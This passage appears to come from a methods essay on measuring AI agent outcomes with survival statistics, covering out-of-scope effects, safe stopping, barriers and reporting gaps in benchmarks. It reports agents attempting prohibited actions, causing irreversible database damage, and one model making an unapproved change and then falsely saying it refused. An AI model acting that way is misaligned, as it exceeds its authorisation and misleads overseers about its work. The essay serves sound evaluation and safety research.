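Dropping the four runs without an end state gives 0.67, which is the share of completions among runs that ended. But the evaluator watched two of those four for all three steps and knows that they didn't complete in that time, so leaving them out discards unfavourable evidence. Dropping only the other two, which were lost, gives 4/8, or 0.50. That is closer but still too high, because a run that completed at step 1 could no longer get lost, so quick successes are overrepresented among the eight.

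The last mistake in the table is probably the one evaluators are most likely to make, since standard software produces it with a single command. To estimate the completion rate, an evaluator marks completions as the event and everything else as censored. The Kaplan-Meier formula then treats an abstaining run like a lost one, as though it might still complete later. It counts the run that abstained at step 1 as 0.47 of a completion and the one that abstained at step 2 as 0.33, although both runs ended without completing. The same calculation for abstention gives 0.28 instead of 0.24. The estimated proportions of completions, abstentions and runs still going then add up to 1.13 instead of 1, which is a sign of the error.

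Medical statisticians have warned about this for years. *Pitfalls and perils of survival analysis under incorrect assumptions*, which concerns deaths from COVID-19, notes that the two methods agree if there are no competing events and that Kaplan-Meier overestimates the incidence if there are. *Modelling competing risks in nephrology research* reports that some researchers read the Kaplan-Meier figure as the probability in an ideal world without the other events. For agents, that would be a world without the command to decline. This reading assumes that runs which abstained would otherwise have completed as often as the rest, which is hard to believe of an agent that declines the tasks it can't do. The evaluator can't check the assumption from the log. *Competing risks data in clinical oncology* calls the independence of competing events untestable, because once one event has happened, nobody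 can observe when the other would have happened. To find out what the agent does when it can't decline, the evaluator has to disable the command and run the agent again.

One minus the cumulative incidence can also mislead, because it includes runs that ended in another way as well as runs still going. In the example it is 0.52, which combines the 0.28 of runs still going with the 0.24 that abstained.

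### How the risk of an out-of-scope effect builds up

Bouke's model estimates how likely an agent is to cause an out-of-scope effect before its budget runs out. It has four hazards per step: *s* for authorised completion, *g* for a safe stop (an abstention or an authorised escalation), *e* for an out-of-scope effect, and *d* for a monitor ending the run. Their sum is *h*. The cumulative incidence of an out-of-scope effect within a budget of *K* steps is

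*F*(*K*) = sum over *t* = 1, …, *K* of *e*ₜ × (1 − *h*₁) × … × (1 − *h*ₜ₋₁).

This is the Aalen-Johansen formula with true hazards in place of estimated ones. If the hazards are the same at every step, it simplifies to

*F*(*K*) = (*e*/*h*) × [1 − (1 − *h*)ᴷ].

The bracketed term is the share of runs that have ended by step *K*, and *e*/*h* is the share of endings with an out-of-scope effect. As the budget grows, the bracketed term approaches 1, so *e*/*h* is also the long-run share of runs that end this way.

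The top two rows of the next table use Bouke's own example, and the other three are additions. No monitor is present.

| *s* | *g* | *e* | By step 10 | By step 50 | Long-run share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | 9.1% | 31.8% | 50% |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 44.6% | 50.0% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 6.5% | 9.9% | 10% |
| 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 9.6% | 39.5% | 100% |
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 6.8% | 11.0% | 11% |

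(Bouke prints 9.2% for the first entry, but the formula gives 9.15%, or 9.1% when rounded from the unrounded value.)

In both of Bouke's cases, half of the runs eventually end in completion and half in out-of-scope effects. But the risk of an out-of-scope effect by step 10 is almost five times as high in one case as in the other, because runs in that case end ten times as fast. A ten-step test would make the slower agent look much safer, although a test of several hundred steps would show no difference. A ratio of good to bad endings is hard to interpret unless the report also gives the step budget.

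In the third row, the agent is just as likely to do something out of scope at each step as in the first row, but it usually stops before that happens. The last two rows are for infeasible tasks, on which the completion hazard is zero. On these tasks, an agent that never stops and has no monitor will eventually do something out of scope, however small the chance at each step. With a stopping hazard of 0.08, the risk never exceeds 11%.

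An operator can also use the formula to find the largest budget that keeps the risk at or below a tolerance *ε*. If *ε* is at least *e*/*h*, any budget meets the tolerance. Otherwise the largest budget is ln(1 − *εh*/*e*) / ln(1 − *h*), rounded down. For the agent in the first row and a tolerance of 5%, this is ln(0.90)/ln(0.98) = 5.2, so the operator can allow five steps. For the agent in the second row, the largest budget is zero because the risk is already 10% at step 1.

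Such a limit holds only if the hazards are constant and don't depend on the budget. Bouke presents it as a property of the model, not a guarantee. Even if the hazards change over time, letting runs continue for longer can't reduce the share that have had an out-of-scope effect.

The risk also grows with the number of agents. If *N* agents work independently, the chance that at least one causes an out-of-scope effect is 1 − (1 − *F*(*K*))ᴺ. For 20 agents with a 9.1% risk each, that chance is 85%. But agents that share a model, a task or a message board are unlikely to be independent, and if all 20 always behaved alike, the chance would stay at 9.1%.

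### Attempts and barriers

An out-of-scope effect occurs only if the agent attempts one and the environment does not block it. Bouke therefore writes the hazard as *e* = *a* × *b*, where *a* is the probability that a run still going makes an out-of-scope attempt at a given step, and *b*, the environment's yield, is the probability that such an attempt has an effect.

Evaluators can estimate both *a* and *b* if the log includes blocked attempts. If a log covers 1,000 steps at risk, and barriers stopped 40 attempts while 10 got through, then the attempt rate *a* is 50/1,000 = 5%, the share of attempts that got through *b* is 10/50 = 20%, and the effect rate *e* is 1%. With a log of only the ten effects, evaluators would get the same *e* but couldn't tell this agent from one that made ten attempts in an environment without barriers. The two cases need different fixes. In a study that Bouke cites,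 one model tried something prohibited in 82% of its runs and succeeded in 41%, so the barriers stopped it in only half of the runs in which it tried.

Both *a* and *b* depend on the agent and the environment together, and Bouke explicitly rejects treating *a* as a property of the agent and *b* as a property of the environment. What an agent attempts depends on the tools it sees, the replies it gets and the barriers it has already hit. Suppose an operator tightens permissions so that *b* falls from 20% to 10%. If *a* stayed at 5%, *e* would halve to 0.5%. But an agent that responds to a blocked route by trying others might raise *a* to 8%, which would leave *e* at 0.8%. Another agent might see no open route and stop trying. The yield *b* also depends on the agent, since an agent that tries only open routes will have a high *b* even where most routes are blocked.

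The product therefore correctly describes one agent in one environment, but it doesn't predict what happens when either changes. To find out, the evaluator has to make the change and measure again. Bouke cites an experiment in which the out-of-scope tools always worked, which fixes *b* at 1. Restoring the original boundary in the agents' context lowered the rate of out-of-scope effects from 62% to 0%. Because the environment let every attempt through both times, the whole drop must have come from the agents making fewer attempts.

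### A study of agents that wait for a reward

Researchers have begun to use survival methods on large numbers of agent runs. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) adapts the Stanford marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one marshmallow now or get two by waiting. The agent has 20 steps. At each step it either claims one marshmallow, which ends the run, or waits, and it gets two if it waits to the end. The study collected 84,540 runs from eight models and varied the character the agent played, whether it could see other agents' choices, and whether it had to question itself before deciding.

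The paper reports that 17.6% of agents claimed early, including 6.2% at the first step. The 17.6% is apparently an average over the 512 combinations of model and condition, because the paper also reports 14,025 early claims, which is 16.6% of the runs.

Bogdanov and colleagues treat the agents that waited to the end as censored at step 20, which is odd because the task ends there. By then the agent has received its two marshmallows and can no longer claim early, so reaching the end is a success. The label doesn't distort the survival curve up to step 20. No valid run left observation earlier and a run can end early in only one way, so the curve is the share of agents still waiting. The label would mislead someone who extended the curve past step 20 or assumed that the patient agents would all have given in eventually.

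The reported median is harder to accept. The paper gives a median time to claim of about 17 steps "among the 17.6% who fail", but its other figures rule this out. It reports a restricted mean survival time of 16.47 steps, which is the area under the survival curve up to the horizon, or the average number of steps that agents waited. (In the ten-run example it is 1 + 0.70 + 0.42 = 2.12 out of 3 steps.) The paper numbers its steps from 0 to 19, so an agent that waits to the end waits 19 steps. The 82.4% who did so contribute 0.824 × 19 = 15.7 steps to the average, which leaves about 0.8 steps for the 17.6% who claimed, or an average of between four and five steps each. If their median were 17, at least half of them would have waited 17 steps or more, and their mean would be at least 8.5.

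The 17 can't be the median of all runs either. More than four fifths of agents never claimed, so the survival curve stays above one half and has no median within the horizon. The most likely explanation is in the paper's appendix, which gives medians of 16.97 for agents that could see the others and 16.99 for agents that couldn't, and describes both as means across cells. The researchers seem to have taken a median for each combination of model and condition, used the end of the task as the median where most agents waited, and averaged the results. The resulting number would not describe any group of agents.

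A companion study, *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung, 2026), has the same problem. It reports a median of 14.8 steps for 19,200 runs of one of the eight models, although only 24.1% of agents claimed. The 12.5% of agents that claimed at the first step made more than half of all claims, so the median among claimers is the first step. When fewer than half the runs reach an end state, it is better to write "median not reached" and give the cumulative incidence at a few chosen steps.

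Both studies also fit a regression to the hazards, with a separate baseline for each step, to estimate how much a condition multiplies the odds of claiming at any given step. In the one-model study, agents that couldn't see the others had 0.78 times the odds of those that could. Across eight models the figure was 0.99, with no sign of a real difference. Requiring agents to question themselves raised the odds in both studies, by 42% and 10%. The regression assumes that a condition has the same effect at every step, which may not be true of a social influence that has to build up.

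### What the estimates take for granted

The estimators assume that censoring is uninformative, so they give biased results if an operator ends the runs that look hopeless. The evaluator can't confirm this assumption from the log, but can calculate how much the result depends on it. In the ten-run example, completion by step 3 would have been 4/10 if neither lost run had completed by then, and 6/10 if both had. The estimate of 0.48 lies between these limits. If 0.40 and 0.60 would lead to different decisions, the evaluator should continue or repeat the lost runs instead of relying on the estimators.

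Steps also have to mean the same thing in every run. If an agent has a hazard of 2% per tool call and makes one call per step, its hazard per step is also 2%. If it makes five calls per step, its hazard per step is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%, although the hazard per call is the same. Similarly, if an agent makes more calls per step as a task goes on, its hazard per step may appear to rise only because of the extra calls.

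Estimates at later steps rest on few runs. At step 3 of the example, only three runs were at risk. If the one that completed had not, the cumulative incidence would be 0.34 instead of 0.48. It helps to print the number of runs at risk below the curve and to end the curve where that number becomes small.

### Resampling whole tasks

Many evaluations run each task several times, but those runs are not independent evidence. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites a finding that, in METR's data, all of an agent's runs on a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

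Treating repeated runs of the same task as independent can greatly understate the uncertainty. Suppose an agent attempts 20 tasks five times each, passes every run on twelve of them and fails every run on the other eight. Its success rate is 60%. A formula for 100 independent runs gives a 95% interval of about ±10 points. But the repeat runs on each task only duplicated the first result, so there are really only 20 observations, and the interval should be about ±21 points.

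A bootstrap deals with this if it resamples tasks instead of runs:

1. Draw 20 tasks at random from the 20, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep all the runs of each task drawn, including the cut-off ones.
3. Calculate the cumulative incidence from these runs.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Tasks can also be related. Five tasks about the same piece of software, for example, may all be hard for the same reason. Zhao therefore resamples whole families of tasks. METR's newer data set has 228 tasks in 79 families. In the marshmallow test, some agents watch each other, so Manakina and colleagues resample whole trials. As a rule, the evaluator should resample the largest unit whose members could influence each other or share a cause. For A and B, with one run per task, resampling tasks is equivalent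 to resampling runs unless the tasks form families.

### Why the pooled hazard falls

Hazards estimated from many tasks together usually fall over time, even if no single task's hazard does. For example, 100 runs might be split evenly between easy tasks, with a completion hazard of 40% at every step, and hard tasks, with a hazard of 5%.

| Step | Easy runs at risk | Hard runs at risk | Pooled completion hazard |
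|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 22.5% |
| 2 | 30 | 47.5 | 18.5% |
| 3 | 18 | 45.1 | 15.0% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 31.5 | 5.6% |

The agent's chances on each task never change. The last column falls because the easy runs finish early, leaving a growing share of hard ones in the risk set. Someone who saw only that column might conclude that the agent loses its way after a few steps. The same mistake is more dangerous with out-of-scope effects, because a falling pooled hazard makes an agent that has behaved for ten steps seem to have become safer.

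The marshmallow data are a mixture of this kind. The pooled hazard drops to a low level after the first step, but of the claims that Bogdanov and colleagues could classify by their stated reasons, 4,545 came from Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and 15 from GPT-4o-mini. Part of the drop must therefore come from impatient models leaving the risk set. Some models also have an early peak when analyzed separately, so this doesn't explain the whole drop. Two have another rise near the end that is barely visible in the pooled curve.

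The pooled cumulative incidence is still correct for that mix of tasks, and only the conclusion about what happens within a single task is wrong. Estimating separate curves for groups of similar tasks partly fixes this. For A and B, the obvious division is between feasible and infeasible tasks, since the completion hazard on an infeasible task is always zero.

The same confusion has affected a debate about how agents perform on longer tasks, where time means how long a task takes a human, not the number of steps in a run. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposed that agents fail at a constant rate per minute of human work. Doubling the length of a task then squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task has a 25% chance of completing a two-hour task. Later analyses, including one by Ord in 2026, found that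 success falls more slowly than this on long tasks and concluded that the hazard declines as a task goes on.

Zhao shows that the data can't support that conclusion. A mixture of tasks with constant but different hazards can produce exactly the same curve as a mixture in which every hazard rises. Repeated runs of the same task can tell these cases apart. In Zhao's model, an agent succeeds on a task of length *t* with probability exp(−*Z* × (*t*/*c*)ᵏ), where *Z* is the task's difficulty, *c* is a constant, and *k* is above 1 if the hazard rises and below 1 if it falls. The probability that two independent runs both succeed is the square of this, which doubles the exponent. Making the task 2^(1/*k*) times as long also doubles the exponent.

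If the hazard is constant (*k* = 1), two successes on a one-hour task are as likely as one success on a two-hour task. The equivalent single task is longer than two hours if the hazard falls and shorter if the hazard rises. For the leading models in METR's newer data, Zhao's median estimate is about 1.4 hours, which suggests a rising hazard.

The evidence for a rising hazard is uneven. No model's 95% interval indicated a fall. Runs in the same batch may agree merely because they shared a server, but the intervals from runs in different batches indicated a rise for all five leading models in METR's older data. In the newer data, only five leading models had enough runs in different batches, and the intervals for three of them indicated a rise. When Zhao used only tasks whose human times METR had measured rather than estimated, the intervals indicated a rise for none of the ten leading models,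 even with pairs from the same batch included. The analysis also assumes that difficulty varies as much among short tasks as among long ones, which the data can't confirm.

Even a *k* above 1 has two possible explanations. Errors may accumulate as an agent works through a task, or tasks that take people longer may be harder for agents in ways that human time doesn't capture. To distinguish these, Zhao proposes giving agents the same task at several lengths, such as the first quarter, the first half and the whole, with repeated runs of each.

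## Comparing agents and reporting the results

Anyone choosing between A and B has to weigh B's justified abstentions and lower error count against its escalations and unfinished runs. The comparison should begin with the full table of end states, because separate percentages hide how outcomes overlap. Hamasaki, He and colleagues (2025), in *A patient-centric paradigm and tool for clinical research*, give the example of a treatment that helps 50 of 100 patients and does an equally important harm to 50. The percentages are the same whether those are the same 50 patients, in which case nobody got the benefit without the harm, or different patients, in which case 50 did. An agent could similarly meet its goal in half its runs and cause out-of-scope effects in half, and only a table that counts each run once shows how many runs met the goal without those effects.

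The next step is to split the table by feasibility. On the 80 feasible tasks, A and B each have 60 verified completions. On the other 20, A had 14 wrong completions or out-of-scope effects and 6 unfinished runs, while B had 4 wrong completions and declined, handed over or didn't finish the remaining 16. On the 20 infeasible tasks, B usually stopped and A never did. A reader who expects fewer infeasible requests than the evaluator included can give those 20 tasks less weight.

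### Putting costs on the outcomes

Suppose a verified completion or a justified abstention costs nothing, an escalation costs *e*, and every other outcome costs 1. The totals are:

- A: 30 wrong completions + 4 out-of-scope effects + 6 unfinished runs = 40
- B: 5 wrong completions + 3 unjustified abstentions + 10 unfinished runs + 8 escalations = 18 + 8*e*

The totals are equal when *e* is 22/8, or 2.75. B is the better choice if an escalation is less than 2.75 times as bad as a wrong completion, and A is better if it is more. The rule for a single escalation from DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju assumes that an error is worse than using a person's labour, and B is better throughout that range. But using the labour can be worse than the error. If an agent drafts party invitations, a bad draft takes seconds to reject, while a handover interrupts a busy designer.

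The other penalties are also debatable, especially giving a deleted database the same penalty as a wrong date. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | B is cheaper if an escalation costs less than |
|---|---|
| As above | 2.75 wrong completions |
| An out-of-scope effect costs 10 | 7.25 |
| An out-of-scope effect costs 100 | 52.25 |
| An unfinished run costs nothing | 3.25 |
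| Only 5% of tasks are infeasible | 1.5 |
| All tasks are feasible | 1 |

None of this requires new runs, because the total is the sum of each count multiplied by its cost. *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?* (2026) uses the same property to compare agents under a large sample of cost weightings without repeating its simulations.

Reports can publish the switching point, the relative weight on cost at which the top-scoring agent changes, so that readers can choose an agent without agreeing on that weight. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, calculates one for agents on τ²-bench, a customer-service test. The score is the success rate minus a weight times the dollars spent per run. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores highest when a dollar is worth less than 5.14 percentage points of success, and o4-mini scores highest above that. A buyer who would never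 give up five points to save a dollar per run would therefore choose Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The switching point is uncertain. With *e* = 1, B's total is 14 lower than A's, with a 95% interval of about 1 to 27 if we treat the two agents' results as independent. By the same calculation, B's total is clearly lower only if an escalation counts as less than about 1.1 wrong completions, and A's is clearly lower only if it counts as more than about 8.5. Between those values, 100 tasks are too few to tell which agent has the lower total. Comparing the agents task by task could narrow the range.

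Public rankings have the same problem. Huang compared the ten highest-ranked submissions on SWE-bench Verified, giving every software project equal weight and treating gaps below 2 points as too small to matter. Of the 45 pairs, 5 had a stable winner, 39 were too close to call, and the result for the remaining pair depended on how much weight each project got. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) found that 225 of 561 pairs of coding agents were statistically indistinguishable on 48 shared tasks. In one such pair, the leader cost $170.78 and the other agent cost $34.16 and scored 14.6 points lower. The two may still differ, so a buyer should test both on more tasks before paying five times as much.

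### Ranking, limits and unweighted tables

Some evaluators would rather not put a cost on each outcome. One alternative comes from clinical trials and is called desirability of outcome ranking, or DOOR. Researchers put the possible outcomes in order from best to worst and compare every patient on one treatment with every patient on the other. Hamasaki and colleagues give the formula:

DOOR probability = (more desirable results + ½ × ties) / all pairs.

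A value of 50% favours neither treatment. For the two agents, a reasonable order would be:

| Rank | End states | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Verified completion, justified abstention | 60 | 74 |
| 2 | Escalation | 0 | 8 |
| 3 | Unjustified abstention, unfinished run | 6 | 13 |
| 4 | Wrong completion | 30 | 5 |
| 5 | Out-of-scope effect | 4 | 0 |

Pairing each of A's 100 runs with each of B's gives 10,000 pairs. B has the better result in 3,742, A in 1,590, and 4,668 are ties. Counting each tie as half a win, the probability that B does better is (3,742 + 2,334)/10,000, or 60.8%. It is 51.9% on feasible tasks, which is close to even, and 97.8% on infeasible ones.

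The same counts can sound more or less impressive depending on the statistic reported. B's win ratio (wins divided by losses) is 2.35, and its net benefit (wins minus losses, as a share of all pairs) is 21.5%. Reed and Gouda (2025), in *Expanding the use and interpretation of patient-centric cardiovascular clinical trial endpoints*, prefer net benefit for conveying effect size because it takes ties into account.

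People may find it easier to agree on how to rank outcomes than on exact weights for them. Reed and Gouda describe a survey of 1,028 patients with an irregular heartbeat, in which the order of nine medical events was consistent across age, sex and race, but the weights varied by sex and race. They also report that patients and physicians often disagree about which events matter most. An agent's developer and the bookkeeper who receives its escalations are likely to disagree in similar ways.

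The drawback is that a ranking doesn't show how much worse one outcome is than another. Even if escalation moves to the bottom of the list, below out-of-scope effects, B still wins with 57.6%. But if an escalation is as bad as ten wrong completions, B's total is 98 and A's is 40, so the ranking leads to the wrong choice of agent. Small differences on a minor outcome can also decide most comparisons. In a heart-failure trial that Reed and Gouda discuss, about two thirds of the wins came from a symptom questionnaire, the lowest-ranked outcome.

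Hamasaki and colleagues therefore also grade outcomes from 0 to 100 and vary the grades to find the "tipping boundary" where the preferred treatment changes. The 2.75 for A and B is one point on this kind of boundary.

Another option is to set a limit on the rate of harmful outcomes, reject every agent that might exceed it, and compare the rest on cost. This suits an operator who can't say how many wrong dates are as bad as one deleted database but is sure that one deletion in twenty runs is too many. The limit should apply to the upper end of the interval. With a limit of 5%, A fails despite its observed rate of 4%, because its true rate could be nearly 10%. B passes, since its true rate is probably below about 3%. An agent that does nothing would also pass, so the operator needs to require a minimum number of verified completions as well. The limit also gives no reason to prefer an agent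 with a rate of 0.1% to one with 4% if both clearly pass.

An evaluator can also publish the table without weights. Huang recommends reporting cost, speed and repeated attempts separately instead of combining them into one ranking without saying so. Readers can then apply their own weights, and the evaluator can't influence the ranking by choosing convenient ones. Occasionally, weights are unnecessary because one agent is at least as good as the others in every row. Usually, each developer can find a row where its agent leads, and a buyer still has to choose between the agents.

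These methods work well together. The evaluator can publish the unweighted table, exclude agents that exceed a preset limit on out-of-scope effects, then compare the remaining agents using preset weights and report the switching point.

### What zero harmful runs can show

B had no out-of-scope effects, but 100 runs can't show that its rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

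*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is roughly 3/*n*.

For 100 runs this gives 2.95%, so B's clean record is compatible with a true rate of about 3%. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that it takes 299 clean runs to show that the rate is below 1%.

A clean record is good evidence against frequent harm but very weak evidence against rare harm. A hundred clean runs are about eight times as likely from an agent with a true harm rate of 2% as from one with 4%, but only 1.05 times as likely from an agent with a rate of 0.05% as from one with 0.1%. Kaur, who works at the research lab of a security company, argues that for rare harms it is more efficient to find better tests than to add runs. For example, ordinary prompts might provoke harm once in 1,000 tries from an unsafe agent and once in 2,000 from a safe one, while a better test provokes it 90% of the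 time from an unsafe agent and 10% of the time from a safe one. One clean result on the better test is then about as strong evidence of safety as 4,400 clean results on ordinary prompts. It is hard to know, however, whether a test separates safe from unsafe agents this well.

The formula also assumes independent runs. If B's 100 runs had been five identical repeats of each of 20 tasks, the upper limit would be 14%.

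Harmful behaviour may be less consistent than that. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, gave nine models access to simulated business databases and compared each database before and after the run. All six model families caused irreversible damage, but no model did so on every run of any task. Claude Opus 4.6 caused damage on one of 20 tasks, in 5 of 32 runs. A single run of that task would show no damage 84% of the time, and an evaluator would need about 18 runs to bring the chance of missing the problem below 5%. Across 13 damaging combinations of model and task, a single run missed the damage 80% of the time. In a second group of models the figure was 57.5%, based on only five combinations.

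Khurdi designed the tasks to make damage frequent, so we can infer little from these rates about ordinary work. But they show a weakness in the test of A and B, which gave each agent one run per task. If B caused damage on some task one time in six, the evaluator would probably miss it. Repeating only the tasks where damage would be worst would help address this with few extra runs.

A count of zero also depends on what the evaluator checked. In 12 of 16 runs on one task, Llama 3.3 70B made a change that required a board's approval and then said it had refused. An evaluator who read only its messages would have recorded 12 safe refusals. The benchmark's own success check passed 18 of 20 damaging runs by three other models on this task, because it covered only the fields that the task mentioned.

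*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm when they report none, and how many patients they studied and for how long. Reports on AI systems often make the second question hard to answer. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compared zero and near-zero results from several developers. OpenAI's results came from repeated runs of one task, Anthropic's counted tasks with 30 attempts each, and a report on Google's Gemini counted challenges with 5 to 30 attempts, so the figures aren't comparable. A result given only as "0%" may also not be zero, since four harmful runs in 1,000 (0.4%) round to 0%.

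### What published evaluations leave out

Bouke's audit gives the fullest evidence on how evaluators report these outcomes. It covers 102 benchmarks and studies from January 2025 to September 2026 in which an agent acts over more than one step. Each measures at least one of unauthorised action, stopping on infeasible tasks, shortcuts that violate the task's specification, exhausted budgets, or persistence. Bouke excluded tests of single replies, such as whether a chatbot refuses a harmful request. He searched until two rounds in a row found nothing new, and filled in the same form for each evaluation. He read 67 in full, 29 partly or through another source, and 6 only as abstracts.

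| Does the evaluation... | Yes | Partly | No | Unclear or not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| treat safe stopping as an outcome of its own? | 26 | 11 | 64 | 1 |
| separate blocked attempts from effects? | 11 | 12 | 79 | 0 |
| separate an exhausted budget from failure? | 10 | 10 | 79 | 3 |
| state whether the agent knew its budget? | 8 | 2 | 90 | 2 |
| release complete step-by-step logs? | 20 | 6 | 33 | 43 |

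The evaluations used 17 different units to measure how long an agent had been acting, and 53 evaluations either counted only whole runs or did not state a budget in the unit they used. Only 20 had separate outcome categories for safe stopping and for harmful or rule-breaking behavior. None published everything needed to estimate how the chances of completing, stopping and doing harm change over a run.

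The exact counts call for some caution. Bouke wrote the questions to suit his own model of how runs end, so an evaluation can score badly for omitting something its designers had no reason to measure. He also did the first reading of every evaluation alone. A second reader read 30, and a third pass revisited 50, including all those that had seemed to release step-by-step logs. The two readers agreed on the unit of measurement in only half the cases, so the figure of 17 units is the least reliable. They agreed in 73% to 77% of cases on whether an evaluation separates exhausted budgets from failure, or blocked attempts from effects.

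Bouke also recorded "no" when an evaluation didn't mention separating exhausted budgets from failure, so some of the 79 may have separated them in their own files without saying so. Bouke calculates that the 79 could rise to 90, and the 26 to 38, if unclear answers went the other way. That range doesn't allow for silent evaluations that did separate the two, so the true number could also be below 79. The count of 90 is less affected because it refers only to what the evaluations state. Separating the two only in unpublished files doesn't help readers of the published results.

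Smaller audits found similar gaps. Zhu and colleagues assessed ten agent benchmarks, and none met all of the audit's reporting criteria. Eight were published without any acknowledgement of weaknesses in their design. Mazaheri and Mazaheri scored fifteen benchmarks on six aspects of agent behaviour and found none with efficiency as a main result. Nobody else has repeated their scoring.

### A minimum record and a minimum table

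Bouke proposes one log entry per step. The fields below combine his list with the ones that A and B's evaluator needs.

| For every step | For every run |
|---|---|
| Run and step number | Task, task family, agent version and harness |
| The agent's action and the environment's reply | Whether the task is feasible, decided beforehand |
| Any out-of-scope attempt, and whether it had an effect | Horizon and budget, and whether the agent knew them |
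| Any attempt to stop or hand over, and whether the harness executed it | End state, and what stopped the run |
| Any question to a person, and the answer | Whether the goal was met, and who or what checked |
| Any action by a monitor | Anything the agent did after an out-of-scope effect |
| Tokens, cost and time | Minutes of human help, and earlier invalid attempts |

The records of each run matter as much as its label. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends publishing actions, screenshots, tool inputs and outputs, times and changes of state. In its tests, one AI judge changed 12 verdicts and another changed 13 when they were not given the screenshots. Without the screenshots, each judge also found only about half as many of the successes that the benchmark had wrongly marked as failures. Evaluators may have good reason to withhold full logs, such as private data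 or secret test answers, but they can still publish how many runs reached each end state at each step.

A published table should account for every run. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) does this for agents in WebShop, a simulated online shop. Of 500 runs, 163 finished normally, 145 reached the step limit, and 192 ended because the software couldn't interpret the agent's output. Without that breakdown, readers could mistake results from the 163 runs that finished normally for results from all 500. *R2A-Sales* (2026), a test of sales agents, has one table that sorts all 10,944 runs by how they ended and another that analyses the causes for the 9,632 that weren't safe successes. It states that the two tables have different denominators.

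Above the table for agent B, the evaluator lists the rules set before the first run: the 50-step limit, the definition of a step, the help people may give, and the method for assigning each run an end state. The evaluator also states that B attempted each of the 100 tasks once without knowing about the limit, and that no runs are missing.

| Agent B | Feasible (80) | Infeasible (20) | All (100) | 95% interval |
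|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified completion | 60 | 0 | 60 | 50–69% |
| Wrong completion | 4 | 1 | 5 | 2–11% |
| Justified abstention | 0 | 14 | 14 | 9–22% |
| Unjustified abstention | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1–8% |
| Escalation | 5 | 3 | 8 | 4–15% |
| Out-of-scope effect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0–3% |
| Unfinished run | 8 | 2 | 10 | 6–17% |
| Other, or invalid | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0–3% |
| *Also recorded:* | | | | |
| Runs with a blocked out-of-scope attempt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1–8% |
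| Unfinished runs with the goal met | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0–5% |
| Stop commands the harness didn't execute | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Minutes people spent on escalations | 60 | 36 | 96 | – |

(The last four rows are new to the example. For zero counts, the interval ends at the one-sided limit.)

The additional rows show that B tried something out of scope in three runs and that barriers stopped it each time, so its clean record partly reflects a well-built environment. An operator with weaker barriers should expect worse results. The recorded minutes also replace a guess about the burden of escalations with a measurement. Each escalation took 12 minutes, so if correcting a wrong completion takes 40 minutes, an escalation takes 0.3 times as long, far below the switching point of 2.75.

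### Questions to ask of someone else's report

Most reports contain much less than this table, but the published numbers often show that something is missing.

1. Does every run appear exactly once? If the categories don't add up to 100%, they overlap or some runs are missing.
2. Did the evaluator remove any runs? Multiply the number of tasks by the runs per task. If the result is larger than the number of runs in the table, some have disappeared. METR's three very different time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol show how much can depend on a few excluded runs.
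3. What happened to runs that reached the limit? If a report states a budget but not how many runs exhausted it, and the failures equal all runs minus the successes, it has probably counted unfinished runs as failures.
4. How many tasks were infeasible, and what earned credit on them? Suspect unlabelled infeasible tasks if every agent's score levels off at about the same point below 100%. If an agent that does nothing scores well, the evaluator has merged inaction with justified abstention.
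5. Does the score count single attempts? A label such as "pass@4" means that at least one of four attempts succeeded, so the failed attempts have dropped out. On τ²-bench, Huang found that this raised scores by 17.7 to 20.4 points.
6. Who decided that a run had succeeded? If the success rate closely matches the share of runs in which the agent claimed success, the evaluator may have merged claims with verified results. The choice of judge can also change the winner. In a set of web tasks that Huang analysed, experts ranked Claude 3.7 Sonnet first, while GPT-4o-mini as judge preferred GPT-4o.
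7. Could a forbidden action have had any effect? A count of zero violations means little if the harness blocked every forbidden call. Bouke cites a study with no unauthorised calls in 840 runs, in which agents nevertheless probed the rules more often when they reasoned at greater length.
8. How many runs does a zero rest on? If the report prints "0%" without a count, no reader can calculate an upper limit.
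9. Did the agent know its budget? If final answers pile up on the last permitted step and the report doesn't mention the prompt, the agent probably knew, and its results may not hold for a different budget.
10. How much did people help? If the report gives a success rate but no minutes or interventions, it may have merged assisted completions with the agent's own.
11. Would other costs change the ranking? If the report gives a combined score without the counts behind it, nobody can calculate the switching point.
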